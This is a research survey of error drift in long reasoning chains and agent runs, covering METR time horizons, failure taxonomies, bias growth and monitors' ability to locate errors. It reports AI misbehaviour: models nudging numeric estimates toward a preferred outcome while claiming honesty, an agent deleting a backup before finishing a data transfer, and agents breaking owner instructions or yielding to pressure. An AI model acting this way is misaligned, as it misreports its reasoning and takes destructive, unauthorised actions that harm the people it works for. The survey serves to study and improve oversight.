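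Strengthening the weak links helped, which it should not have done if they were only a symptom of failure. The gains are better evidence than the maps that weak links cause failures, though the researchers call the causal link "suggestive rather than formally proved". StepFlow also strengthens links between steps, so only some of the gain can come from restoring contact with the question. Among the AIME problems that it corrected, the researchers attributed 38% of the original failures to a forgotten premise and 34% to a calculated result that was not carried forward properly. They report 60 such problems, the total number in the two exams, so they probably counted some more than once. A useful control would be to strengthen the links to irrelevant text by the same amount.

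The question can also influence late steps too much. According to *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a question can prompt the model to guess the answer before it reasons systematically. If its reasoning then disagrees with the guess, the model tends to keep rechecking its work, so the first impression leads to wasted steps late in the chain.

### Attention to images

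Drift may be a greater risk with images, because a chain can repeat the wording of a question but can only describe a picture. A vision-language model converts the image into tokens, which normally enter the context once, before the reasoning starts.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five tests of perception. They also gave less attention to the image and more to the written instructions than the base models did, and this difference grew when the researchers lengthened the chains.

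Liu and colleagues changed the length of chains by adding or subtracting a small multiple of the average difference between the model's internal states in long and short chains. Accuracy generally rose with length and then fell. It tended to peak at longer lengths on mathematical questions about figures than on questions that mainly test perception. The chains in this comparison had at most 600 tokens for reasoning and 300 for perception, so the results are weak evidence about chains of several thousand tokens.

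RH-AUC summarises the balance between perception and reasoning. It is the area under a curve of perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy at several chain lengths, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63. These values suggest that each model's scores are rescaled to its own range. If so, the measure is hard to interpret, because a model whose perception gets steadily worse as its reasoning improves would score 0.5, and so would a model in which both improve together.

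Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, checked whether models stop attending to the relevant parts of an image. Annotators drew boxes around these parts in 900 questions from three tests, and the researchers measured attention at seven points in the answers of three reasoning models with up to about 8 billion parameters. From the first reasoning token to the last answer token, attention to the boxed regions fell by more than half for every model on every test, and by 91% in one case.

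Some of this fall is unavoidable, because attention is divided between the image and the text, and only the text grows. As the two Qwen models attended less to the image, a growing share of their remaining attention to it went to the boxed regions. Training can probably slow the decline but not prevent it. In *Remember-R1* (2026), attention to the image fell over the reasoning steps even in a model trained to keep using the image.

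The harm from losing attention to the image depended on the task. On MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions, Raghu and Pandev found that two of the three models were wrong more often than their confidence suggested when their attention to the image was low. They found no such effect on MathVista, which tests mathematics with figures. A model may be able to read the numbers off a figure once and then work entirely in text. Rejecting the confident answers with the least attention to the image lowered the error rate among the accepted answers by up to 1.9 percentage points on MMMU-Pro, but raised it by about as much on MathVista.

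Other studies measure how widely attention spreads over the image, and they disagree about whether narrowing or spreading is the problem. Peng, Lv and Hu (2026), in *ReGround*, found that attention narrowed during reasoning in 98.0% of 2,510 cases and treated this as a sign that the model was losing touch with the image. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) reports that prompts such as "think step by step" spread attention to irrelevant parts of the image, and that right answers go with more attention to the relevant parts. Narrowing would help if the model settled on the right detail, so the spread of attention is a poor measure of drift unless researchers also check where it goes.

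### Whether the answer still depends on the image

A more direct test is to remove the image. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They gave QVQ-72B-Preview, a large reasoning model, questions from MathVista, leaving out the 30.9% it could answer from the text alone. They then cut each chain at one of eight points, deleted the image and let the model finish.

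The model scored 43.1% with the image available throughout and 40.9% when it lost the image halfway through the chain. Losing the image early lowered the score by about 20%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too heavily on its own text in the second half. But the small drop could also mean that the model had already written down everything it needed from the image, as a careful person might. Their questions came from MathVista, where Raghu and Pandev found low attention to be harmless. Removing the image could lower scores more on tasks that require looking at it repeatedly, such as comparing two maps.

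The test also cannot show whether looking again would have helped the model. To find out, researchers have to show it the image a second time. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), attention to the image fell to almost nothing during ordinary reasoning. It jumped when the researchers inserted either the image again or just a sentence such as "I need to see the image" at four points in the chain. The researchers report that encouraging models to look more often in this way also improves their reasoning.

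Peng and colleagues, however, found that reconsidering an answer after seeing the image again could lower accuracy if the model had no specific indication of what to check, because it sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Accuracy rose by several points on some tests when the model first identified the detail it might have misread. Reflecting on the text without the image helped much less. Attention broadened in 94.4% of cases after the image reappeared, so renewed attention alone cannot be enough to correct an error.

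### Preferences that replace the input

If the input has less influence on late steps, a model's own biases may have more. In multiple-choice questions, a model may tend to pick the first option. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that bias towards certain answer positions grew with chain length in 12 of 13 configurations. In one model, resuming a chain from later points raised the share of answers that shifted to the favoured option from 16% to 32%.

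Difficulty could again explain the link between chain length and a preference for one answer position, because hard questions tend to produce both longer chains and more guesses, and guesses would reveal such a preference. Resuming chains from chosen points is a better test, but any shift it finds may still have a superficial cause. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment with interrupted chains, Qwen3-8B moved towards option A late in its chains because of a formatting command.

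Two other studies comparing models with and without reasoning found different effects on position bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), reasoning strengthened the position preference of three small models and gave a fourth, Qwen3-8B, a stronger preference for the opposite position. Choices also generally became more deterministic, which may partly explain these changes. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models were less affected by where a relevant document appeared in the input, though this bias concerns finding information rather than choosing an option.

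#### Social bias

Studies of social bias mostly rely on correlations. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that longer reasoning predicted biased outputs even after it adjusted for overthinking (excessive deliberation). However, *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found correlations between length and correctness of only −0.15 to −0.23, so length accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in correctness.

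*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) followed pairs of prompts that should receive the same answer. The gap in the model's confidence between the two prompts grew steadily along the chain when the model ended up treating them differently, and stayed near zero when it ended up treating them alike. The study attributes both patterns to the model becoming more confident in whichever answer it is already moving towards. But sorting the pairs by their final outcome makes such patterns likely, because a pair that ends in confident disagreement must have moved apart at some point.

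#### Varying the amount of reasoning

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tests whether more reasoning changes six biases known from human psychology. It uses 30 decision problems, each in two versions that differ only in something that should not affect the choice, such as an irrelevant number. The bias score is the shift in a model's average choice between the versions, divided by the length of the answer scale.

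He set four limits on the number of reasoning tokens and recorded how many each model used on average.

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

The token limits effectively controlled only Claude's reasoning. GPT-5.1 used about the same number of tokens at every limit above 0, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the limit of 1,024. Kraishan therefore analysed the tokens used instead of the limits. No model's biases reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer. GPT-5.1's biases grew slightly, but the comparison was mainly between no reasoning and about 100 tokens of it. Claude's trend was flat. With 30 problems and fairly short chains, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

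One of the six biases was anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The average anchoring score was 0.163, on a scale from −1 to 1. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering lowered the score on all five anchoring problems, but by only 0.015 on average, which could be due to chance.

#### Estimates that move towards a preferred outcome

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet in which an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side to a donation to a bad cause. The threshold was the model's median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini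 3.1 Pro landed on the good side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 58% of the time.

In one chain, an estimate below 40 million would benefit a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and moved through 52.6, 48 and 41 million to a final answer of 36 million, while repeatedly stating that its estimate was honest. The model kept returning to the threshold, so its late steps had not lost touch with the prompt. But the threshold apparently influenced the estimate when it should not have.

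Longer chains were less biased in most of the models, but in every model the bias grew from the first estimate in a chain to the last. Betley and colleagues attribute much of this to when models stop reasoning. Most models reasoned for longer if their first estimate fell on the bad side. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting ended on the good side in 92% of cases when its first estimate was there, and in 48% when it was not.

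These two figures can produce both patterns. If half the chains started on each side, 70% would end on the good side, so the bias would grow as the chains went on. But chains that started on the bad side, which tend to be longer, would end on the good side only 48% of the time, so they would look less biased than the rest.

To separate the effect of length from this selection, the researchers raised the reasoning-effort setting, which lengthens reasoning regardless of the first estimate. Bias fell in this task and in another where models were supposed to choose randomly between leisure activities. This is evidence that longer reasoning does not by itself give a model's preferences more influence, although a higher setting may also change how a model reasons.

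## Errors over the course of long agent runs

An agent's tools can expose its mistakes, but they can also make them permanent. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a database agent that deletes a backup before it finishes transferring the data.

Long runs may also exceed the model's context. The harness, the software that runs the model's commands and manages its context, then cuts or summarises older text. In another case from Wang and colleagues, the harness drops earlier notices about who owns which files, so the agent no longer has them. Such a failure comes late in the run, but the model may still be reasoning as well as it did at the start. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the harness often limits the length of the tasks an agent can complete, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a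 better harness.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how agents cope with long tasks comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and about 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and their successful times set the length of most tasks. AI agents then tried the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

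P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length in human time and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the formula gives 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was about 50 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made recent models' horizons too long, and estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the collection contained few tasks that long. A few tasks can also change the estimate considerably. It fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes when the 15% of tasks that are public were left out (METR, 2026, technical note). When METR added an early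 version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some capabilities but were weaker where success depends on judgment. For example, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

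The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

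### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the constant-error formula with minutes in place of steps. On this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a 16-hour one, because the longer task is equivalent to two eight-hour tasks in a row. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore a half-life, since each additional eight hours of work halves its chance of success.

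In this model, the half-life h determines the horizon at every success rate. The probability of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), so the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.322, given how noisy the measurements are.

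Ord took the constant rate as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent that eventually repairs nine in ten of its mistakes can still fail at a constant rate. Suppose again, as in the two-state formula for recovery, that an agent goes off track with probability 0.01 at each step and returns with probability 0.1, but that it cannot undo one in ten of its mistakes. The share of runs on track is then 84% after 100 steps, 58% after 500 and 37% after 1,000. After the first few dozen steps, this share falls at a constant rate, with a half-life of about 760 steps, set by the mistakes that the agent cannot undo.

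### Failure rates that appear to fall

Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, on METR's data. In this model, the probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k). The failure rate is constant if k = 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1. With k = 0.6, for example, the rate at ten hours is 40% of the rate at one hour. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model, with the best models mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. For the people who attempted the tasks, k was about 0.37.

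In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he was persuaded to give up the constant hazard rate because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

METR's 80% horizons support the same conclusion. In the Weibull model, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322^(1/k), so each measured ratio implies a value of k. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's report on the model, as quoted in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, and the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from the adjustments in METR's technical note.

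| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | any | 0.32 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 | 0.49 |

All three ratios are below 0.32, but the decline from model to model may not be real. When METR fits its curve, it assumes that success on very short tasks is almost certain, so a few failures on those tasks flatten the whole curve. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR recalculated the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. That change alone more than doubles the ratio, to over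 0.2.

Errors in the human times also lower the ratio. With corrections for these errors, METR's note reports ratios of 0.17 to 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 across four different curves. The corrections are very uncertain, but the ratios remain well below the 0.32 expected if all tasks shared one constant failure rate, which is fairly good evidence against such a rate.

The data are much less informative about which curve should replace it. Hamilton's comparison favoured the Weibull curve for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. The two curves are nearly identical for success rates between 20% and 80% but differ greatly outside that range. Ord notes that the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. Estimates of how long a task an agent can complete with that reliability are therefore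 very uncertain.

#### Easy and hard tasks

Hamilton interprets the falling rate as a sign that models "get better over time" during a task. METR's data can't show this, because they include only whether an agent passed or failed each task, not when it went wrong. The failure rate "at 60 minutes" comes from comparing runs on 60-minute tasks with separate runs on different, slightly longer tasks.

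Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each half, but its overall 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Its overall failure rate therefore appears to fall over time, as in the earlier example of mixed problems.

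METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of human time carried the same risk of failure, six runs per task, METR's current number, would all give the same result on only 3–7% of such tasks. Whether GPT-5 succeeds therefore depends much more on the task than on chance during the run.

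Differences between people could also explain some of the gap between humans and agents. The human results combine people of different ability, and the more able ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks even if nobody's failure rate fell during a task. The low human value of k is therefore only weak evidence that humans correct errors better.

### Human time is not position in a run

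A task's length in human time is also a poor guide to how many steps an agent will take. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go, while a person would build it in stages. A task that takes a person two hours may therefore take some agents many more steps than others.

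METR also excludes the kind of task that would best isolate the effect of position. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share the work. This makes sense for measuring ability, but running a model through such a series would show whether it does worse on the 900th problem than on the first. METR's long tasks are closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, so their later stages may also be harder than the earlier ones.

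Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of 228 METR tasks was for 26 AI models. Overall, difficulty rose with the time humans need to complete a task, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. If each minute carried the same risk of failure, a 30-minute task would offer 15 times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute one, so the number of chances cannot simply be proportional to human time. Errors in the recorded times may explain some of the irregularity, since METR relied on expert estimates for 29% of the tasks.

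### Where and why runs fail

Wang and colleagues studied how failures change with task length by building tasks they could extend in stages. The agents browsed websites, operated a computer through typed commands, queried databases and controlled simulated robots. Some extensions inserted necessary steps into a task, such as extra permission checks, and others combined several separate tasks into one. The main results come from agents using GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

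Wang and colleagues report that as they extended the tasks, success rates at first stayed fairly stable or declined gradually, then dropped sharply. The drop came later for computer and database tasks than for web tasks, and performance on robot tasks got much worse even with minimal extensions.

They attribute the decline to small error rates that compound, but compounding at a constant rate would produce a different curve. If each subtask succeeds 80% of the time, overall success falls from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41% as subtasks are added, so the first extension causes the largest drop. A stable stretch followed by a collapse needs another explanation, such as a context that fills up or harder later subtasks. The second is plausible because some extensions added conditions and nested decisions as well as steps.

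#### Seven types of failure

Wang and colleagues also sorted the failed runs into seven types. The first four in the table, which they group as problems that arise while the agent works, made up 72.5% of failures. They attribute the last three, which made up the other 27.5%, to the agent's design.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails because the agent lacks permission, and the agent doesn't notice |
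| Instruction | Told to change permissions on all files "except those of mine", the agent changes them all |
| Planning error | A robot starts stacking blocks before it has cleared the space |
| History error accumulation | A table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses it |
| Memory limitation | The agent scrolls through a long list and loses the figures it saw at the start |
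| Catastrophic forgetting | Told to buy only new products, the agent later puts a refurbished one in the cart |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that a database column exists and keeps using its name |

History error accumulation is the failure type closest to error propagation. It belongs to the larger group, which accounts for 72.5% of failures, so its own share must be lower. Wang and colleagues do not name it among the main causes, emphasising planning errors, memory limitation and forgetting instead. However, memory limitation and forgetting together account for at most 27.5% of failures, so they are hard to call dominant.

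The shares also depend on how runs with several types of failure were labelled. The two groups add up to 100%, so each run apparently received one main label. If an agent makes a bad plan and then builds on it for 50 steps, the label could be either planning error or history error accumulation. A language model assigned the labels after a check on 40 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with one human expert was 0.84, while agreement between two experts was 0.61. The model may have reproduced one person's interpretation of the categories.

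Wang and colleagues say that planning errors often arise early and make later actions go wrong, but the seven error types don't record when an error occurred. The action-by-action labels from Fan and colleagues are better evidence on timing, but they don't identify the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. Finding it requires correcting each suspected step and rerunning the agent from there.

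### Losing sight of the instructions

Catastrophic forgetting in an agent is a form of input drift, because the instruction may still be in the context when the agent violates it. Wang and colleagues describe an email agent whose owner told it at the start never to answer requests from outside the organisation. After hundreds of turns of routine internal mail, it answered a polite enquiry from an outsider. In another case, an agent repeatedly refused a request but gave in under sustained emotional pressure. These single incidents show that such failures happen, but not whether they become more likely with each step.

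According to Serval, Arike and colleagues (2025) found that agents drift from their goals under pressure from competing objectives. But they measured drift once per run, so their results do not show how the risk changes from step to step. Serval also cites Laban and colleagues (2025), who found that models that take a wrong turn in a conversation do not recover. A conversation is more like a chain of thought than a programming task in that a wrong turn may go unnoticed unless the user objects.

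Repeating the instructions to counter drift can backfire. In his 400-step ledger task, Serval repeated the rules before every record in eight runs, and in all eight Qwen3-8B made a mistake in recognising duplicates within the first 25 steps. Without the repeated rules, such mistakes were rare before step 200. In another test, he listed the codes that the model had already seen. This roughly halved the rate of duplicate errors, from 0.39% to 0.19% per step, but the model lost count of the records in all 20 runs, which it never did without the list. Serval tested one small model with its reasoning switched off, and larger models may cope better. But a harness that adds helpful text at every step may improve one part of a task and damage another.

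### Recovery with and without outside feedback

Agents seem to recover much better when something outside the model reveals the mistake. Models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information, a finding Chen and colleagues list among the field's important negative results. Serval's ledger is a clear example, since the model corrected its altered count only when reminded of the right number.

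Those reminders were ideal feedback, because they were always right and stated the answer. Real tools usually report only that something is wrong. They can still help a lot, and Kwa and colleagues name the ability to adapt to mistakes as one of the main reasons time horizons have grown. Their agents could run commands and see the results. But better models also reason better and use tools better, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from feedback.

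Feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. In Wang and colleagues' examples, one agent repeats a click that has already failed, and another continues as if a rejected command had worked. Some mistakes produce no warning. Later queries on the table that wrongly includes deleted records run without errors, but their totals are too high. Tools are therefore better at exposing mistakes that stop a program than mistakes that give a plausible wrong result, and the second kind can spread through the rest of a run.

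Code can also pass its tests and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data. An agent that stops when the tests pass would stop too early if the tests are weak.

Agents do worse when success is harder to check. METR reports that they performed worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. One possible reason is that agents get poorer feedback during the run. Another is that reinforcement learning has mainly improved coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, as Newsroom America notes. A third is that automatic scoring may miss faults that a person would notice. Running the same agent on the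 same tasks with and without its test results would separate the effect of feedback from the other two.

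## What the evidence implies for monitoring long chains

A monitor is a person, model or program that reads a chain or an agent run to find errors. Close reading takes time or computation, so a monitor may have to choose which steps to read.

### An expected-loss rule

The expected loss from step k is

L(k) = e(k) × s(k) × c(k),

where e(k) is the chance of a new error at that step, s(k) is the chance that the error survives uncorrected, and c(k) is its cost if it does. A monitor that catches every error it reads should pick the steps with the highest L(k).

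Only new errors belong in e(k), because any wrong steps that follow from a mistake are already part of its cost.

Suppose a chain has 90 steps and the monitor can read 30 of them. Under a uniform rule, it reads 10 steps in each third. Under a start-weighted rule, it reads 20 in the first third and 10 in the middle, and under an end-weighted rule, it reads 10 in the middle and 20 in the last third. The table uses invented numbers, and its last three columns give the average loss each rule prevents. Cells with three figures give values for the first, middle and last thirds, in that order.

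| Invented case | Error rate | Chance of survival | Cost in dollars | Start-weighted | Uniform | End-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early errors waste more work | 2%, 2%, 2% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 100, 60, 20 | 26 | 18 | 10 |
| Late errors leave less time for repair | 2%, 2%, 2% | 10%, 30%, 90% | 100, 100, 100 | 10 | 26 | 42 |
| Late steps fail more often, but early errors cost more | 1%, 2%, 3% | 50%, 50%, 50% | 90, 45, 30 | 13.50 | 13.50 | 13.50 |

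A rising error rate is therefore not enough to justify reading the end of the chain. In the third case, late steps are three times as error-prone as early ones, yet the monitor's choice of rule makes no difference.

Real monitors also miss errors, so L(k) must also be multiplied by the chance of spotting an error at step k. If the monitor in the second case catches 90% of errors in the first third, 50% in the middle and 10% in the last, each of the three rules prevents a loss of 6.60 dollars. Reading only the middle third would prevent a loss of 9 dollars.

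### Where errors arise and survive in agent runs

The evidence doesn't support one monitoring rule for all tasks. First errors come early in some tasks and late in others, and inserted errors tend to do the most harm late in short chains but early in long ones.

The position of errors varies in agent runs too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science, in which people had marked the first mistake. In the runs chosen for its benchmark, first mistakes fell at a wide range of positions. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looked instead for the decisive error in 486 failed runs. This error often came in the middle or later, because the agents spent their early steps gathering information.

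Reading only the end of a run would still be a poor strategy. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run, compared with 39% in the last third. In 84.1% of the failed programming and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct on its own.

After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the programming tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the failing tests and error messages that programming agents receive. They describe the comparison as provisional, and the computer-use tasks may have been harder. Still, a monitor with limited time should probably prioritise steps that no test will check.

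Errors also cluster. In programming runs, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If a step's chance of being wrong depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, a cluster would last 1.7 steps on average in programming and 2.4 in computer use. A monitor that reads every tenth step would then sample only about 17% of the clusters in programming and 24% in computer use. When it finds an error, it should also read the neighbouring steps, especially the earlier ones, where the error may have started.

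### Finding errors by position and length

Errors may be harder to find in some positions than in others. Xu and colleagues gave twelve models two tasks that test this. In the search task, a model received the question, the steps so far and two candidate next steps, and had to pick the right one. In the step-judging task, it received a whole solution together with the correct answer, and rated every step. As errors came later, scores generally fell on the search task but not on the step-judging task, where some improved.

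A monitor that checks a chain as it is being generated is in a similar position to a model doing the search task, because the later steps don't exist yet. Reading a finished chain is more like step-judging, except that the monitor rarely has the correct answer. The solutions were short, with most errors between steps 2 and 10, so the results provide little evidence about step 300.

Models have become much better at finding the first error on some tasks. Von Recum and colleagues tested this on BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of reasoning chains for five kinds of puzzle, marked for errors. The table gives the share of chains in which each model found the right step.

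| Task | GPT-4 | o3 | Qwen3-30B, no reasoning training | Qwen3-30B, reasoning model | R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 88.7% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 35.8% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 82.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 25.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 91.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 92.0% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 86.8% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 64.3% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 29.2% |

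Von Recum and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do substantially better than GPT-4. This is true of o3 on all five tasks, but R1-Distill-Llama-70B, also a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4 on two of them. Between the two Qwen3 models, which are the same size, the reasoning version had almost no advantage in arithmetic or in tracking objects.

Reasoning models showed no such advantage on DeltaBench, where He and colleagues asked models to identify every wrong section in long chains. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the wrong sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were wrong. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, found 28%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models.

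The two tests differ in ways that could explain the conflict. The BIG-Bench Mistake puzzles follow fixed rules, so a model can find an error by redoing each step. Long chains contain false starts and changes of plan, and the critics were worse at recognising strategy errors than calculation errors. About 27% of the sections in DeltaBench were also redundant, so a monitor that reads everything processes a lot of unnecessary text. The critics were models from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably score higher.

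The critics scored markedly lower on chains of 4,000–7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000–3,000. Process reward models, which are trained to score individual steps, held steady as chains grew. He et al. attribute this to the models reading one section at a time. However, these models scored lower than the critics overall, so their scores had less room to fall.

### Monitors that read very long agent runs

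Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models from 2026 on agent runs of up to 200 steps. The best found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed programming runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Finding the approximate location was easier, with GPT-5.5 coming within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of programming runs. Those runs average 28 steps, so a random window of the same size (seven steps) would contain the mistake about a quarter of the time. A model could therefore help a human reader narrow the search, but it would often point to the wrong place.

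They also report that telling whether a run failed is much easier than locating the mistake, but this is doubtful for the longer runs. Their scores rise when a model flags failed runs, and most of the runs had failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would score 67.5 in programming and 85.7 in computer use. The best models scored only 69.9 and 88.2. The problem is clearer in the share of correct runs that GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged, which can be calculated from the published figures.

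| Type of run | Average steps | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | First mistake found exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 10 | 79% | 11% | 63% |
| Programming | 28 | 82% | 55% | 22% |
| Computer use | 33 | 98% | 80% | 32% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite bias in programming. It wrongly flagged only about 17% of correct runs but missed 68% of the failed ones. Fan and colleagues examined two models' step labels in detail and found that both also rated an agent's steps as correct too often.

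The three types of run differ in more than length. Rahman and colleagues state that errors in locating the mistake are also largest on the longest runs within each type, but the figure they refer to is still a placeholder. Some decline in accuracy on longer runs is unavoidable, since a random guess has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the right step in a 10-step run but only a 1 in 120 chance in a 120-step run.

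Other studies also found that errors are hard to locate in very long runs. Qi and colleagues had seven models look for the decisive error. The models found it in 42–53% of customer-service and similar runs, which averaged 29 steps, but in only 7–17% of programming runs, which averaged about 120. The specialised method introduced in *DeFA* (2026) found the responsible step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), accuracy had no clear relation to length in one collection, but very long runs were especially hard in another. According to Qi and colleagues, these collections averaged about 9 and 52 steps respectively, so the first may not have contained runs long enough to show a decline.

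### Judges that see the reasoning

Showing a monitor more of the chain does not always help. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge whether an answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning that led to it. The table gives their results for 500 factual questions answered by Qwen3-8B, which got only 23.2% right. The percentages are calculated separately for wrong and right answers.

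| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

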